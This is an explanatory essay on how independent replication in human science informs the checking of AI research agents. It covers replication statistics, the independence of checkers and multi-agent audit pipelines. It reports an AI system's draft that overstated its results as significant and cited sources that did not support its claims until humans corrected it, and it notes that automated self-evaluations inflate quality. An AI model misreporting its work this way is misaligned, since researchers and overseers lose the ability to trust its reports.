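# What independent replication in science suggests about verifying AI research agents

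## What is self-verification, and what makes a replication independent?

Replication is the repetition of a scientific study to find out whether its result holds. Research teams often repeat their own studies, and outsiders sometimes repeat them too, but the teams confirm their own findings more often than the outsiders do. This difference now matters for artificial intelligence, because AI systems have begun to do research and to check it. An *AI research agent* is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or analyses and writes up the findings with little human direction. Most are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for writing and running code. When such an agent reports that it has checked its result and found it correct, a reader has to decide how much to believe the report.

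The AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic published the estimate in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Humans supervised the work, but the company's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, so the estimate is itself a small example of self-verification.

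In *self-verification*, the agent or team that produced a finding checks it. In an *independent replication*, people or systems that had no part in the original work test the finding again on new evidence. Human science also has *same-team replication*, in which the team repeating a study includes at least one of its original authors. The word "verified" in a report could mean anything from a second look at a table to a new experiment.

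### One experiment and its numbers

Suppose an agent tests whether a chatbot solves mathematics problems better when told to write a plan first. The agent collects 200 problems, adds the instruction to 100 chosen at random, and uses a marking program to score each solution from 0 to 100. The solutions with a plan average 66 marks and the others 60. The agent concludes that planning improves mathematical reasoning and says it has verified the result.

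Whether a six-mark difference is large depends on how much scores vary, so researchers convert it into an *effect size*. For two groups, they usually use Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. If the averages are 66 and 60 and the standard deviation is 20 marks, d is (66 − 60) / 20 = 0.3. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

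The planning group might have been given easier problems by chance. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the instruction had no effect. Here, the answer is about 3.5% of the time. Many fields use a threshold of 5%, so the agent may call its result *statistically significant*.

When an instruction has no effect, one test in twenty will still cross that line, and the result is a *false positive*. If the agent tries six useless wordings and reports only the best, the chance that at least one crosses the line rises to about 26%, assuming the tests are independent. Reporting only what worked is a *questionable research practice*, a choice that raises the rate of false findings without any fabrication. Stopping data collection when the results look favourable is another. *Preregistration* guards against both by having the researcher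 fix the hypotheses and analyses in a dated record before seeing the data.

A study can also miss a real effect. Its *power* is the probability that it reaches significance when the effect exists. With 100 problems in each group and a true d of 0.3, power is only about 56%, so an honest repeat of a true finding would fail more than four times in ten. Raising power to 80% takes about 175 problems in each group. A single failed replication may therefore mean only that the replication was too small.

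### Four ways of checking it

Disciplines differ in how they use terms for repeating a study, and some use them in opposite senses. In the *Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies*, published by the open-science community FORRT, Röseler, Wallrich and colleagues (2025) distinguish reproductions, which use the same data as the original study, from replications, which use different data. The different data may be a part of the original sample that the first analysis left out.

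In its plain sense, a *reproduction* means rerunning the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. For example, someone runs the agent's script on its file of 200 scores and checks whether the results are 66 and 60. Language models have become very good at this. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

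In a *robustness check*, the checker analyses the same data in another reasonable way, for example by leaving out the ten hardest problems or comparing medians instead of averages. The FORRT handbook counts this as a second kind of reproduction because it uses no new data.

A *close replication* follows the original method as exactly as possible on new data. It would use the same chatbot, instruction, and marking program with a new set of problems. A *conceptual replication* tests the same idea with a deliberately different method. It might give physics problems to a different chatbot, ask for an outline instead of a plan, and have teachers do the marking.

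Whether a replication counts as close depends on what the finding is about. FORRT gives the example of an experiment first run in winter and repeated in summer. If the theory concerns colour perception, the repeat is close, but if it concerns people's current taste for tea, the season is a real difference. Close replications bear more directly on whether the original result is credible, and conceptual ones on how widely it applies, so a failed conceptual replication is hard to interpret. The handbook cites a 2020 study by Landy and colleagues, in which separate groups of researchers designed their own tests of the same hypotheses and in some cases reached opposite conclusions, although the theories gave no reason to expect this. The handbook also recommends reproduction before replication, because it takes fewer resources and can show whether a replication is worth doing.

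Suppose the marking program in the invented experiment gives extra marks for length, and a chatbot that writes a plan also writes longer answers. The reproduction would match the original result exactly. The robustness check would still find the six-mark difference with the hardest problems removed, and the close replication would find it on new problems because it uses the same marking program. Planning may not improve mathematical reasoning at all, even though all three checks seem to confirm that it helps. The difference would disappear only if somebody marked the answers in another way.

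This is a *shared error*, a mistake that the producer and the checker both make for the same reason. A close replication with 175 problems in each group and a sound marking program passes about 80% of the time if planning really has an effect of d = 0.3. If planning does nothing, the replication passes about 2.5% of the time (half of the 5%, since a chance difference is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one). The 2.5% is the check's *false confirmation rate*, the probability that it passes a false finding. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the outcome is if the finding is true than if it is false, which for a pass is 80 / 2.5 = 32. If the replication instead uses the flawed marking program, and that program alone accounts for the six marks, it passes 80% of the time even though planning does nothing. Even if it never missed a real effect, its likelihood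 ratio would be 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, so a confirmation would provide almost no evidence that planning works.

### Degrees of independence

New data alone do not make a check independent. A checker can share the producer's data, code and measures, as in the example, or its assumptions, such as the belief that marks track reasoning. An AI checker can share the producer's training and therefore its blind spots. A checker can also share the producer's incentives or employer, which affect how hard anyone looks for an error and what happens after one is found. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the possible checkers of an agent's work can be roughly ranked by it.

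| Checker | What it usually shares with the producer | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent in the same session | Everything, including the reasoning that led to the result | A second look |
| A fresh copy of the same model | Training, operator, and whatever files the operator hands over | No memory of the earlier reasoning |
| Another model, same operator | Operator, files, probably some of the training text | Training, at least in part |
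| Another laboratory with its own AI systems | The published method, often the published code and measures | Employer, incentives, usually data |
| An outside human team | The published method, the habits of the field | Judgement that does not come from a language model |

Current systems occupy most of the table's upper rows. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a model that learns to check itself within its own reasoning. To build the training examples, a supervisor model monitored another model's research and inserted a check wherever searches became repetitive, progress stalled or a key conclusion needed confirming. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends checks from further down the table, with separate subagents for validation and different language models for the original work and its verification, so that one model's blind spots matter less.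 *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) combines machine and human checks. Its audit agents examine the full record of the work on each hypothesis, and a human scientist then selects, revises or replaces the next hypothesis.

The order is only rough. A human team at another university will repeat the error if it downloads the flawed marking program, while the original agent may find the error if it sends fifty answers to a teacher for marking. A checker can be distant in one respect and close in another, so its independence has to be judged for each mistake, by whether it shares the thing that caused that mistake.

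The assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is an example of such a mixture. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff did not work for Anthropic, but most of their evidence came from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its employees. Anthropic also had the right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material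 had been redacted. A third party cannot re-examine the evidence that Anthropic supplied.

Outsiders often have even less to work with. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. They also point out that an agent's ability to criticise its own work does not guarantee that the work has been independently checked.

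### The checks an agent runs on itself

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of language-model agents that turns a research brief into a manuscript, with checks at each stage. The system of the same name, which Sakana AI released in October 2026, has more built-in self-verification than most.

Checking starts before any experiment. One agent designs the study, and another reviews and repairs the design. A drafting agent then writes two evaluation programs, one to score candidate solutions during the search and one to test the winner at the end. A judging agent verifies that the two programs are independent and use separate data. Under the FORRT definition, the final test is a modest replication because it uses data that played no part in choosing the winner. But the same drafting agent wrote both programs from the same design, so a scoring rule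 that favoured longer solutions could end up in both. The reviewing agents would then have to notice it.

During the search, an ideation agent may read earlier results but may not run anything. It must write a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a rubric, which is a list of conditions the work must meet. A separate execution agent then edits the program, scores it and checks it against the rubric. This partly resembles preregistration, though the ideation agent has already seen the results of earlier attempts. Rubrics can catch a good score obtained by the wrong means. In a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method, one rubric prohibited reintroducing backpropagation indirectly. But the system checks the rubric separately from choosing the best program so far, so a working program with a higher score can take the lead without meeting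 every condition.

Once the search is over, other agents remove the winning program's new components one at a time to see which of them matter (researchers call this ablation). They can also repeat runs with different random seeds to see how much of a gain is luck. The writing agent must link each claim to its source, and an audit agent with a read-only copy of the files looks for numbers and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. An AI reviewer also scores the manuscript, but Lange and colleagues treat the score as a guide to how good the paper would look to reviewers, not as proof that it is correct. Their caution is reasonable, since automated self-evaluations tend to rate research more highly than human reviewers do, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

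Human researchers used a development version of the system for the backpropagation project and checked its output before submitting the paper to a conference, which accepted it. The draft overstated some of its results. Where the system had written that its method "significantly exceeds" the standard one, the researchers added the missing statistical analysis and changed the claim to "performs on par". They also removed several citations that did not support the statements attached to them. Because this was a development version, the episode is not a fair test of the finished system's audit agent. But such an agent is meant to catch errors of this kind, and here people outside the chain of agents caught them.

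## How much more often do teams confirm their own findings than outsiders do?

About half of published findings in the social sciences hold up when researchers try to repeat them, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026). The estimate comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The project drew papers at random from 54 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Researchers completed tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, and reviewers examined each plan before the work started. A replication counted as successful if its result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, 9.7% gave a significant result with an opposing pattern, and about 40% showed no effect.

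The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one thing that goes with variation in another, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%. If the original effects were as large as reported, small samples were not the main reason, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Some shrinkage would occur even in an honest literature, since the project picked only positive results. Studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to reach significance, and their replications don't share that upward bias.

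The 49.3% figure also depends on what counts as success. Across the project's 13 measures, the success rate ranged from 28.6%, when the original effect had to fall within the replication's margin of error, to 74.8%, when analysts pooled the old and new data. A fair comparison of insiders and outsiders therefore has to use the same measure for both.

### Education and psychology

SCORE provides a base rate, but seeing whether it matters who repeats a study requires sorting replications by authorship. Makel and Plucker (2014) did this for education in *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty*. They searched the complete publication history of 100 leading education journals and found that only 0.13% of the articles were replications. Of these replications, 67.4% confirmed the original findings, 19.5% had mixed results and 13.1% confirmed none of them.

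Replications succeeded less often the further removed they were from the original team. *Study details shortage of replication in education research* (2014), a press release from the American Educational Research Association, which publishes the journal, gives the success rates. When the original authors repeated their work within the same publication, 88.7% of the replications succeeded. When at least one original author took part but the replication was published separately, 70.6% succeeded. When the team was entirely new, 54% did.

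The 88.7% is a poor guide to how reliable self-confirmation is, because authors who put two experiments in one paper know both results before they submit it. If the second had failed, they might have left it out or never written the paper. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* (Kunert, 2016) reported that a repeat of this kind does not seem to make outsiders more likely to replicate a finding. The better comparison is between 70.6% and 54%, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Selective publication may explain part of that gap too, since a team can also choose not to publish a disappointing follow-up study.

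Psychology shows a gap in the same direction. In *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) covered 100 psychology journals back to 1900. About 1.6% of the articles used the word "replication". They read a random 500 of those and judged 68% to be actual replications, which puts the overall replication rate at 1.07%. Most of these replications succeeded, but success was significantly less likely when they shared no author with the original article.

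Such counts are weakest in how they search for replications. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* (2026) took a sample of 1,224 older psychology articles without searching a database first. Nearly 20% of them explicitly described some form of replication, far more than the earlier estimate of about 1%. Searching databases for the word misses over 80% of the articles whose authors identify a replication, because a database holds few details about each article. Makel had answered a version of this objection in an interview with the news site Inside Higher Ed, arguing that a replication that isn't labeled as one doesn't do a replication's full job. That may be true of its usefulness to other scientists, but the search will still distort the comparison if teams repeating their own work describe it differently from outsiders.

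In special education, the answer may depend on how reviewers identify replications. CASPER's *Replication Research in Special Education*, a collection of abstracts from a 2016 journal issue, includes two reviews that disagree. Makel and several co-authors searched 36 journals for articles described as attempts to replicate an earlier finding. More than 80% of these replications succeeded, and the success rate was significantly higher when they shared an author with the original study. Cook and three co-authors examined all 83 intervention studies that six journals published in 2013 and 2014. They counted a study as a replication based on its purpose and its comparison with earlier results, regardless of what it was called. They found 26 replications, half of which shared an author with the original study, and this made no difference to success.

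The result from Cook and colleagues is weak evidence that no gap exists, however, because a comparison with 13 studies on each side would miss even a true gap of 80% against 50% more often than not. In *An Inadvertent Concurrent Replication*, Lemons and colleagues (2016) reported a third review, which they had done without knowing that Makel's team was doing nearly the same one. They identified 70 replications and also found that success was more likely when the replication shared an author with the original study. The two teams agreed on only 15.2% of the articles to include, so the pattern probably does not depend on a few odd cases.

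The share of replications that teams do themselves varies just as widely. The original team did 48.2% of the replications in the education journals that Makel and Plucker studied. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of 177 replication and reanalysis studies from 2018 and 2019, found that only 9.0% shared an author with the original study. About two thirds had neither a shared author nor any reported contact with the original team.

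### Social priming

The gap is much wider in social priming, an area of psychology that studies how slight cues supposedly change the way people think or behave. In one experiment, people who encountered the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than people who encountered "soccer hooligans". Other researchers predicted that words related to old age would make people walk more slowly.

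For *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2024), Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues collected the close replications in this field. They preregistered their question, search and inclusion rules. Their search of the PsycINFO database in spring 2020 returned 2,342 hits, reference lists and conference programmes added 28 records, and four coders screened them all. A close replication had to name the experiment it was repeating and test an effect on thoughts, attitudes or behaviour, not merely on how readily a related idea comes to mind. The original had to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but the replication did not. The final set excluded studies without usable statistics, included a few that other researchers pointed out, and contained 70 replications of 49 findings.

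Mac Giolla and colleagues then sorted these by authorship. Twelve of the 18 same-team replications found a significant effect in the original direction, but none of the 52 independent ones did. The average effect was d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.58) in the same-team replications and 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) in the independent ones, compared with 0.72 in the original studies.

Luck cannot explain this difference. If priming does nothing and 2.5% of attempts falsely confirm it, 52 attempts would produce 1.3 successes on average, and none at all about a quarter of the time. The outsiders' record is therefore what we would expect if the effect did not exist. At the same rate, the original teams' 18 attempts would produce less than half a success on average, but they had 12. Either the original teams could produce an effect that nobody else could, or something in how they ran, analysed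 or published their studies made it look as if there was one.

The two groups differed in more than authorship. Successful replications were smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for unsuccessful ones. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. The groups also tested partly different findings, since independent teams had tried 35 of the 49 and only the original authors had tested the other 14. Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may have picked the findings they most doubted. If so, the failed independent replications exaggerate how fragile the rest of the field is.

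Defenders of priming have argued that the effects are delicate and depend on context, so a failed replication may only have missed the right conditions. This is a reasonable explanation for one failure, but applying it to the whole set requires hidden conditions to have cancelled the effect in all 52 independent attempts, which involved more than 160 researchers. A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues did conclude that priming is real, after correcting for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no such correction is perfect, and that a synthesis of biased studies will also be biased.

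A shared author is also a crude marker of dependence, since a former student who repeats a supervisor's experiment without the supervisor counts as an outsider. But such misclassification would normally make the two groups look more alike, and here they hardly overlap. The field was already notorious for failed replications when the review began, so its gap is better evidence of how large the difference can become than of how large it is in science generally.

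### Failures that researchers remember

Published replications leave out the attempts that researchers never published. Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) asked about those attempts directly in *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*. Of the 1,630 biomedical researchers who gave usable answers, 874 had tried to repeat one of their own published studies, and 373 of them (43%) had failed at least once. In the same group, 880 had tried to repeat another team's published study, and 724 of them (82%) had failed at least once.

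These percentages show how many people had ever failed to repeat a study, not how often attempts failed. Someone who has tried to repeat ten studies by others and one of their own has had ten times as many chances to fail with the others. The answers also rely on memory and on each person's idea of a consistent result, and only 7% of the researchers who received the survey answered it. Still, the difference is large and in the same direction as in the published record.

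The survey also shows that researchers seldom share the results of these attempts. Among those who had tried to repeat their own work, only 36% had published their most recent attempt. And 85% of respondents said that no other researcher had ever contacted them about failing to reproduce one of their findings, although nearly half of them had failed to reproduce somebody else's.

### Developers who evaluate their own products

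Similar gaps appear where researchers evaluate something they have made. *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares evaluations carried out or paid for by a teaching programme's developer with independent evaluations. It uses data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews evaluations of teaching programmes.

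Wolf and colleagues compared evaluations of the same programme, because the developers who commission studies might be the ones with better programmes. They also adjusted for other features of the studies. In their summary, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, they report that effects were 1.7 times as large in developer-commissioned studies as in independent ones. If independent evaluators found that a reading programme raised scores by d = 0.10, the developer's studies would typically show d = 0.17. A study by an outside evaluator counts as developer-commissioned if the developer paid for it.

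Psychologists and psychiatrists use questionnaires and checklists to judge whether a prisoner or patient is likely to become violent. The people who design these tools often study how well they predict violence. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) gathered results for nine common tools from 104 samples, covering 30,165 people. Twelve of the samples came from studies co-written by a designer of the tool.

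They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags somebody who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags somebody who does not. A useless tool scores 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flagged half of the people who do not go on to offend, it would catch about 75% of those who do at a ratio of 3.08, and about 86% at 6.22.

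This result is less robust than the headline figures suggest. When Singh and colleagues counted only people at high risk as flagged, rather than including those at moderate risk, they found no clear authorship effect. The difference was also not significant when they treated a tool's translators as designers, and it was only borderline significant after they adjusted for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the people assessed. With only 12 designer samples, it is hard to tell whether the effect is fragile or the analysis lacked statistical power.

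Earlier reviews of the same question had disagreed. Blair and colleagues reported that three tools performed better in studies run by their designers. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of those three, reanalysed the evidence for their own tools and found similar accuracy whoever ran the study. A master's thesis by Guy, supervised by designers of well-known risk tools, also found no difference. Singh and colleagues criticise the statistics in both reviews that found no difference, so the disagreement need not come from the reviewers' interests. Readers of the original studies could seldom have taken such interests into account, because 25 of the 83 studies had a designer or translator of the tool as an author and none of the 25 disclosed it as a conflict of interest.

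### Who did the work, and which algorithm they used

Researchers train machine learning models to predict which parts of a program probably contain bugs. Most of their experiments compare classifiers, the algorithms that sort code into likely faulty and likely sound. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, pooled 600 results from 42 such studies by 23 research groups. The research group explained 31% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 1.3% for the classifier.

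Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, reanalysed the same data and objected that groups tend to reuse their materials. Thirteen of the 23 groups had worked with only one family of datasets, so a difference that seems to come from the group could come from the data. When explanations overlap in this way, the method Shepperd and colleagues used attributes most of the effect to whichever one the analyst enters first. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then looked only at results on data from Eclipse, an open-source programming tool. In those results, the choice of metrics (the measurements of the code that go into the model) mattered more than the group.

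Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) responded in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* that the Eclipse data made up only 21% of the results and came from seven groups. They repeated the analysis on a larger subset, 351 results from 14 groups that had all used NASA data. In that subset, the research group explained 21.2% of the variation and the classifier 4.9%. For Eclipse the figures were 3.6% and 2.4%, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion.

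The critics were right that the 31% figure combines the influence of the researchers with that of their materials. Shepperd and colleagues accept that "research group" probably stands in for things like expertise and preferred ways of analysing data. The NASA result is still a problem for a field that mainly compares classifiers. It also comes from computer experiments on shared data, which are much more like the work of an AI research agent than a trivia test is. But it can't be used to measure the gap between insiders and outsiders, because nobody in these studies was trying to repeat a particular earlier finding.

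### The comparisons side by side

Only the rows for education, psychology, special education and social priming compare the success of replications. The biomedical survey also covers replications, but it relies on what people remember. Software defect prediction provides the least direct evidence, followed by the evaluations of teaching programmes and risk tools, where a new evaluation tests how well a product works in a new setting and need not repeat an earlier study.

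Among the replications with usable rates, teams confirmed their own findings more often than outsiders did, by margins ranging from about 17 percentage points in education, for repeats in a new publication, to 67 in social priming. The education figure is the better guide for a field that nobody singled out for its failures, although it covers only published replications that a search could find.

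| Field and source | Original team or interested party | Outsiders | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, Makel and Plucker | 88.7% succeeded in the same publication, 70.6% in a new one | 54% succeeded | Published replications |
| Psychology, *Replications in Psychology Research* | More likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed | Published replications |
| Special education, Lemons and colleagues | More likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed | Published replications |
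| Special education, Cook and colleagues in CASPER | No difference | No difference | 26 studies that met criteria for a replication, whatever their label |
| Social priming, Mac Giolla and colleagues | 12 of 18 succeeded, d = 0.40 | 0 of 52 succeeded, d = 0.002 | Close replications |
| Biomedicine, Cobey and colleagues | 43% of those who tried had failed at least once | 82% of those who tried had failed at least once | Researchers' memories of replications |
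| Teaching programmes, Wolf and colleagues | Effects 1.7 times as large | Baseline | Separate evaluations of the same programme |
| Violence risk tools, Singh and colleagues | Odds ratio 6.22 | Odds ratio 3.08 | Separate studies of the tools' accuracy |
| Software defect prediction, Shepperd and colleagues | No such split | No such split | Variation in results: 31% by research group, 1.3% by classifier |

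## Is the gap due to bias, or to skill and selection?

Whether to believe the original teams or the outsiders depends on why the original teams succeed more often. If they run the experiment better, their confirmations should count for more than the outsiders' failures. Their confirmations should count for much less if they drop the attempts that fail, or adjust an analysis until it works. Researchers have defended both explanations, and several projects have tried to test them.

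### The case for the original teams

Original researchers may have a feel for their experiments that outsiders lack. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, defend a version of this idea based on effort. They reviewed 36 projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social psychology experiment. Only four found a significant effect in line with the original after pooling the laboratories' data. Baumeister and colleagues assume that everyone was honest but had different incentives. People testing their own theory want participants to understand the task and care about it. One researcher told them that his training had stressed starting each session with small talk so that the participant would pay attention. A laboratory that joins a large replication often gets its publication whatever the result, so it may collect its data as fast as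 it can.

They have some evidence for this. Replicators often discarded 20–40% of their participants, usually under preregistered rules about errors and inattention. Quite a few replications also failed their *manipulation check*, a test of whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change. If an experiment on sadness and arithmetic doesn't make anyone sadder, it hasn't tested whether sadness affects arithmetic. The objection is sound for those replications. Baumeister and colleagues add that none of the original studies reported such a failure, but this is weaker evidence because a journal would probably have rejected an original study whose treatment had failed.

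Other defenders appeal to hidden conditions, which psychologists call unknown moderators. In *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science*, Cesario (2014) argued that we should expect the effects of slight cues to vary with the details of the experiment and the people in it. He thinks that researchers could in principle predict this variation, but that a failed replication is uninformative until a theory specifies the conditions. In *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, Stroebe and Strack (2014) objected that exact repetition focuses on the phenomenon when researchers should care about the mechanism behind it. Stroebe later added that copying a procedure exactly can be a weakness if its effect depends on culture.

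Zwaan (2014), in *During the investigation*, compared this reasoning to that of a team that rolls a 20, can't say why, and tells others there is no point in repeating the roll, yet still counts its 20 as a scientific finding. The comparison is unkind but fair, because a team that doesn't know which conditions its effect depends on can't be sure its explanation of the effect is right.

The gap could also come from which studies each group replicates. A team may repeat the findings it trusts most, while outsiders choose the ones they doubt. Outsiders may even benefit from a failed replication. Baumeister and colleagues cite a survey in which economics editors preferred failed replications to successful ones, presumably because a success only confirms what readers already believe.

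These explanations, and the rival one that original teams are biased, lead to different predictions.

| Explanation of the gap | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Original teams have skills that outsiders lack | Replicators with more experience or expert advice find larger effects |
| Effects depend on hidden conditions | Effects that survived changes of method in the original paper do better with outsiders |
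| Teams repeat strong findings, and outsiders repeat doubtful ones | The gap disappears when both repeat the same findings |
| Outsiders gain from failures | Outsiders succeed more often when a journal accepts their study before seeing the result |
| Original teams hide failures or adjust their analyses | The gap disappears when everyone preregisters and publishes every result |

### Does expertise help?

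*No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (Protzko and Schooler, 2020) examined 100 replications of five psychology experiments. For each experiment, 16 to 23 laboratories followed a single protocol approved by the original authors or like-minded colleagues, and the organisers published every laboratory's result. Protzko and Schooler measured skill by the h-index, which is 10 for a researcher with ten papers that have at least ten citations each. The measure is crude, but a defender of the skill explanation had proposed it.

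The replicators' h-indices ranged from 0 to 54 and had no clear relationship with the effects they found. When Protzko and Schooler pooled the four experiments with comparable measures, the margin of error included an increase in effect size (d) of at most 0.05 for every ten extra points on the index. In one of the experiments, on whether self-control runs out with use, researchers with higher indices found smaller effects, though this may be due to chance.

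Only one of the five effects clearly replicated, which limits the test, because skill can't help a researcher find an effect that doesn't exist. The one that replicated was verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later, and the h-index still made no difference to the size of the effect. Citations may measure the wrong skill, since a researcher with many well-cited papers may not be good at talking with participants.

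Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning which laboratories received expert advice. They recruited 21 American laboratories to repeat an experiment in which thinking about their own death made Americans prefer the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of a critical one. Half of the laboratories used a protocol based on long exchanges with the original authors, including informal tips. The rest had to design their own replication from the published article and could not ask an expert for help. If unwritten knowledge mattered, the advised laboratories should have found a larger effect.

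With more than 2,200 participants, neither group found an effect. Klein and colleagues called this the worst possible outcome for their question, since advice can't improve the replication of an effect that never appears. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalyzed the data under many different inclusion rules and mostly found evidence against the effect. The timing may have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one original author had said they would not run the study then.

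This result prompted Baumeister and colleagues to write their review. One of them had long disputed the theory behind the experiment, but his own laboratory had found the effect more than a dozen times, so he concluded that something must be wrong with large replications. His scepticism about the theory makes wishful thinking less likely, but his laboratory's successes are weak evidence unless we also know how many times it tried.

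A third project, *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), chose findings for which expert advice had the best chance of helping. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, had reported independent replications of 100 findings. The original researchers had objected beforehand to the designs of 11 of these replications, and only one of the 11 succeeded. Gilbert and three co-authors then cited the unresolved objections as a likely reason for the failures. *Many Labs 5* revised the designs for ten of the 11 and sent them to expert reviewers, many of whom had done the original research. Laboratories then ran both the old and revised designs, with almost 14,000 participants in total.

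The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones. None of the old designs gave a significant effect. Two of the ten revised designs did, but only one of those two was clearly better than the old design. That one tested people's willingness to reconcile after a conflict, and the replicators had adapted the materials and tried them out on the new participants beforehand. The effect was still two thirds smaller than the original. For another finding, on racial attitudes, the revised design did significantly worse than the old one and gave a result in the wrong direction.

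Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is useless. The old designs already used the original materials, and some of the ten findings may be false. But the project is strong evidence against the claim that most of these replications failed because of flaws an expert could have spotted. If original teams have a skill that explains their success, they seem unable to pass it on in writing.

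### Do hidden conditions explain the failures?

Kunert used the Open Science Collaboration's replications to test the hidden-conditions explanation. In 44 of the 100 cases, the original paper had already repeated the effect at least once, usually with a different method. An effect might, for example, appear only in the morning without anyone having noticed. If a team changes the task and materials and still finds the effect, it has given such hidden conditions more chances to interfere. An effect that survives should be more robust than one shown only once, so it should also replicate more often for outside teams, especially those that copy the original method closely and so change less than the original team did.

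Effects that the original teams had repeated themselves did no better in independent replications. Outsiders replicated 12 of 42 such effects (29%), compared with 22 of 54 that the original teams hadn't repeated (41%). Kunert calculated a Bayes factor of 8.72 in favour of no advantage, which means the data were 8.72 times as probable if internal repeats made no difference as if they helped. This is what we would expect if the original teams had reached their results through questionable research practices. A team that stops collecting data at a favourable moment can do so in the second experiment as well as the first, so the second adds little evidence that the effect is real.

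The evidence is not conclusive. The repeated and unrepeated effects Kunert compared may have differed from the start, since authors may have repeated the ones they or their reviewers found least convincing. Social psychology, where replications fail more often, supplied 69% of the repeated effects and only 46% of the others. Within social psychology, repeated effects still replicated less often (5 of 29, against 8 of 25 for the others). Within cognitive psychology they replicated slightly more often (7 of 13 against 14 of 29), but that sample is too small to support a conclusion. The internal repeats were also mostly conceptual replications, which varied the method more than the setting. An effect that depended on something peculiar to one university's students could therefore appear in every experiment in a paper and still fail to replicate elsewhere.

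Protzko and Schooler also point out that if the original team has a special skill, it will use it in every experiment it runs, so its internal repeats will again fail to predict what outsiders find. Kunert's result therefore counts against hidden conditions but can't distinguish skill from bias. For that we have to rely on the weaker evidence from the studies of expertise.

The social priming replications offer a separate test of whether hidden conditions explain the gap. If a necessary condition had been present in some outside laboratories and absent in others, their results should have varied more than sampling error would produce. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that sampling error could account for practically all the variation among the 52 independent results, but only about 25% of the variation among the 18 same-team results. A condition missing from every outside laboratory would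 also fit this pattern, but it would be hard to distinguish from an effect that only its discoverers can find.

### What else differed in the priming studies

The original teams' 12 successes in priming also tended to come from small studies, and only one of the 12 was preregistered. Small studies without a preregistered plan are the easiest to abandon or adjust, so they would leave the most opportunity for bias.

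However, a lack of preregistration can't explain the gap by itself. The published counts imply that at least 26 of the independent replications weren't preregistered, and none of those succeeded. At most 17 same-team replications weren't preregistered, and 11 of those succeeded. Both groups could adjust their analyses, but only the original teams had an obvious reason to adjust them in favour of the effect.

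The choice of findings is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. For 14 of the 49 findings, only the original authors attempted a replication. Those findings account for at least 14 of the 18 same-team replications, so at most four could be of findings that outsiders also tested. The review therefore compares different teams almost entirely on different findings.

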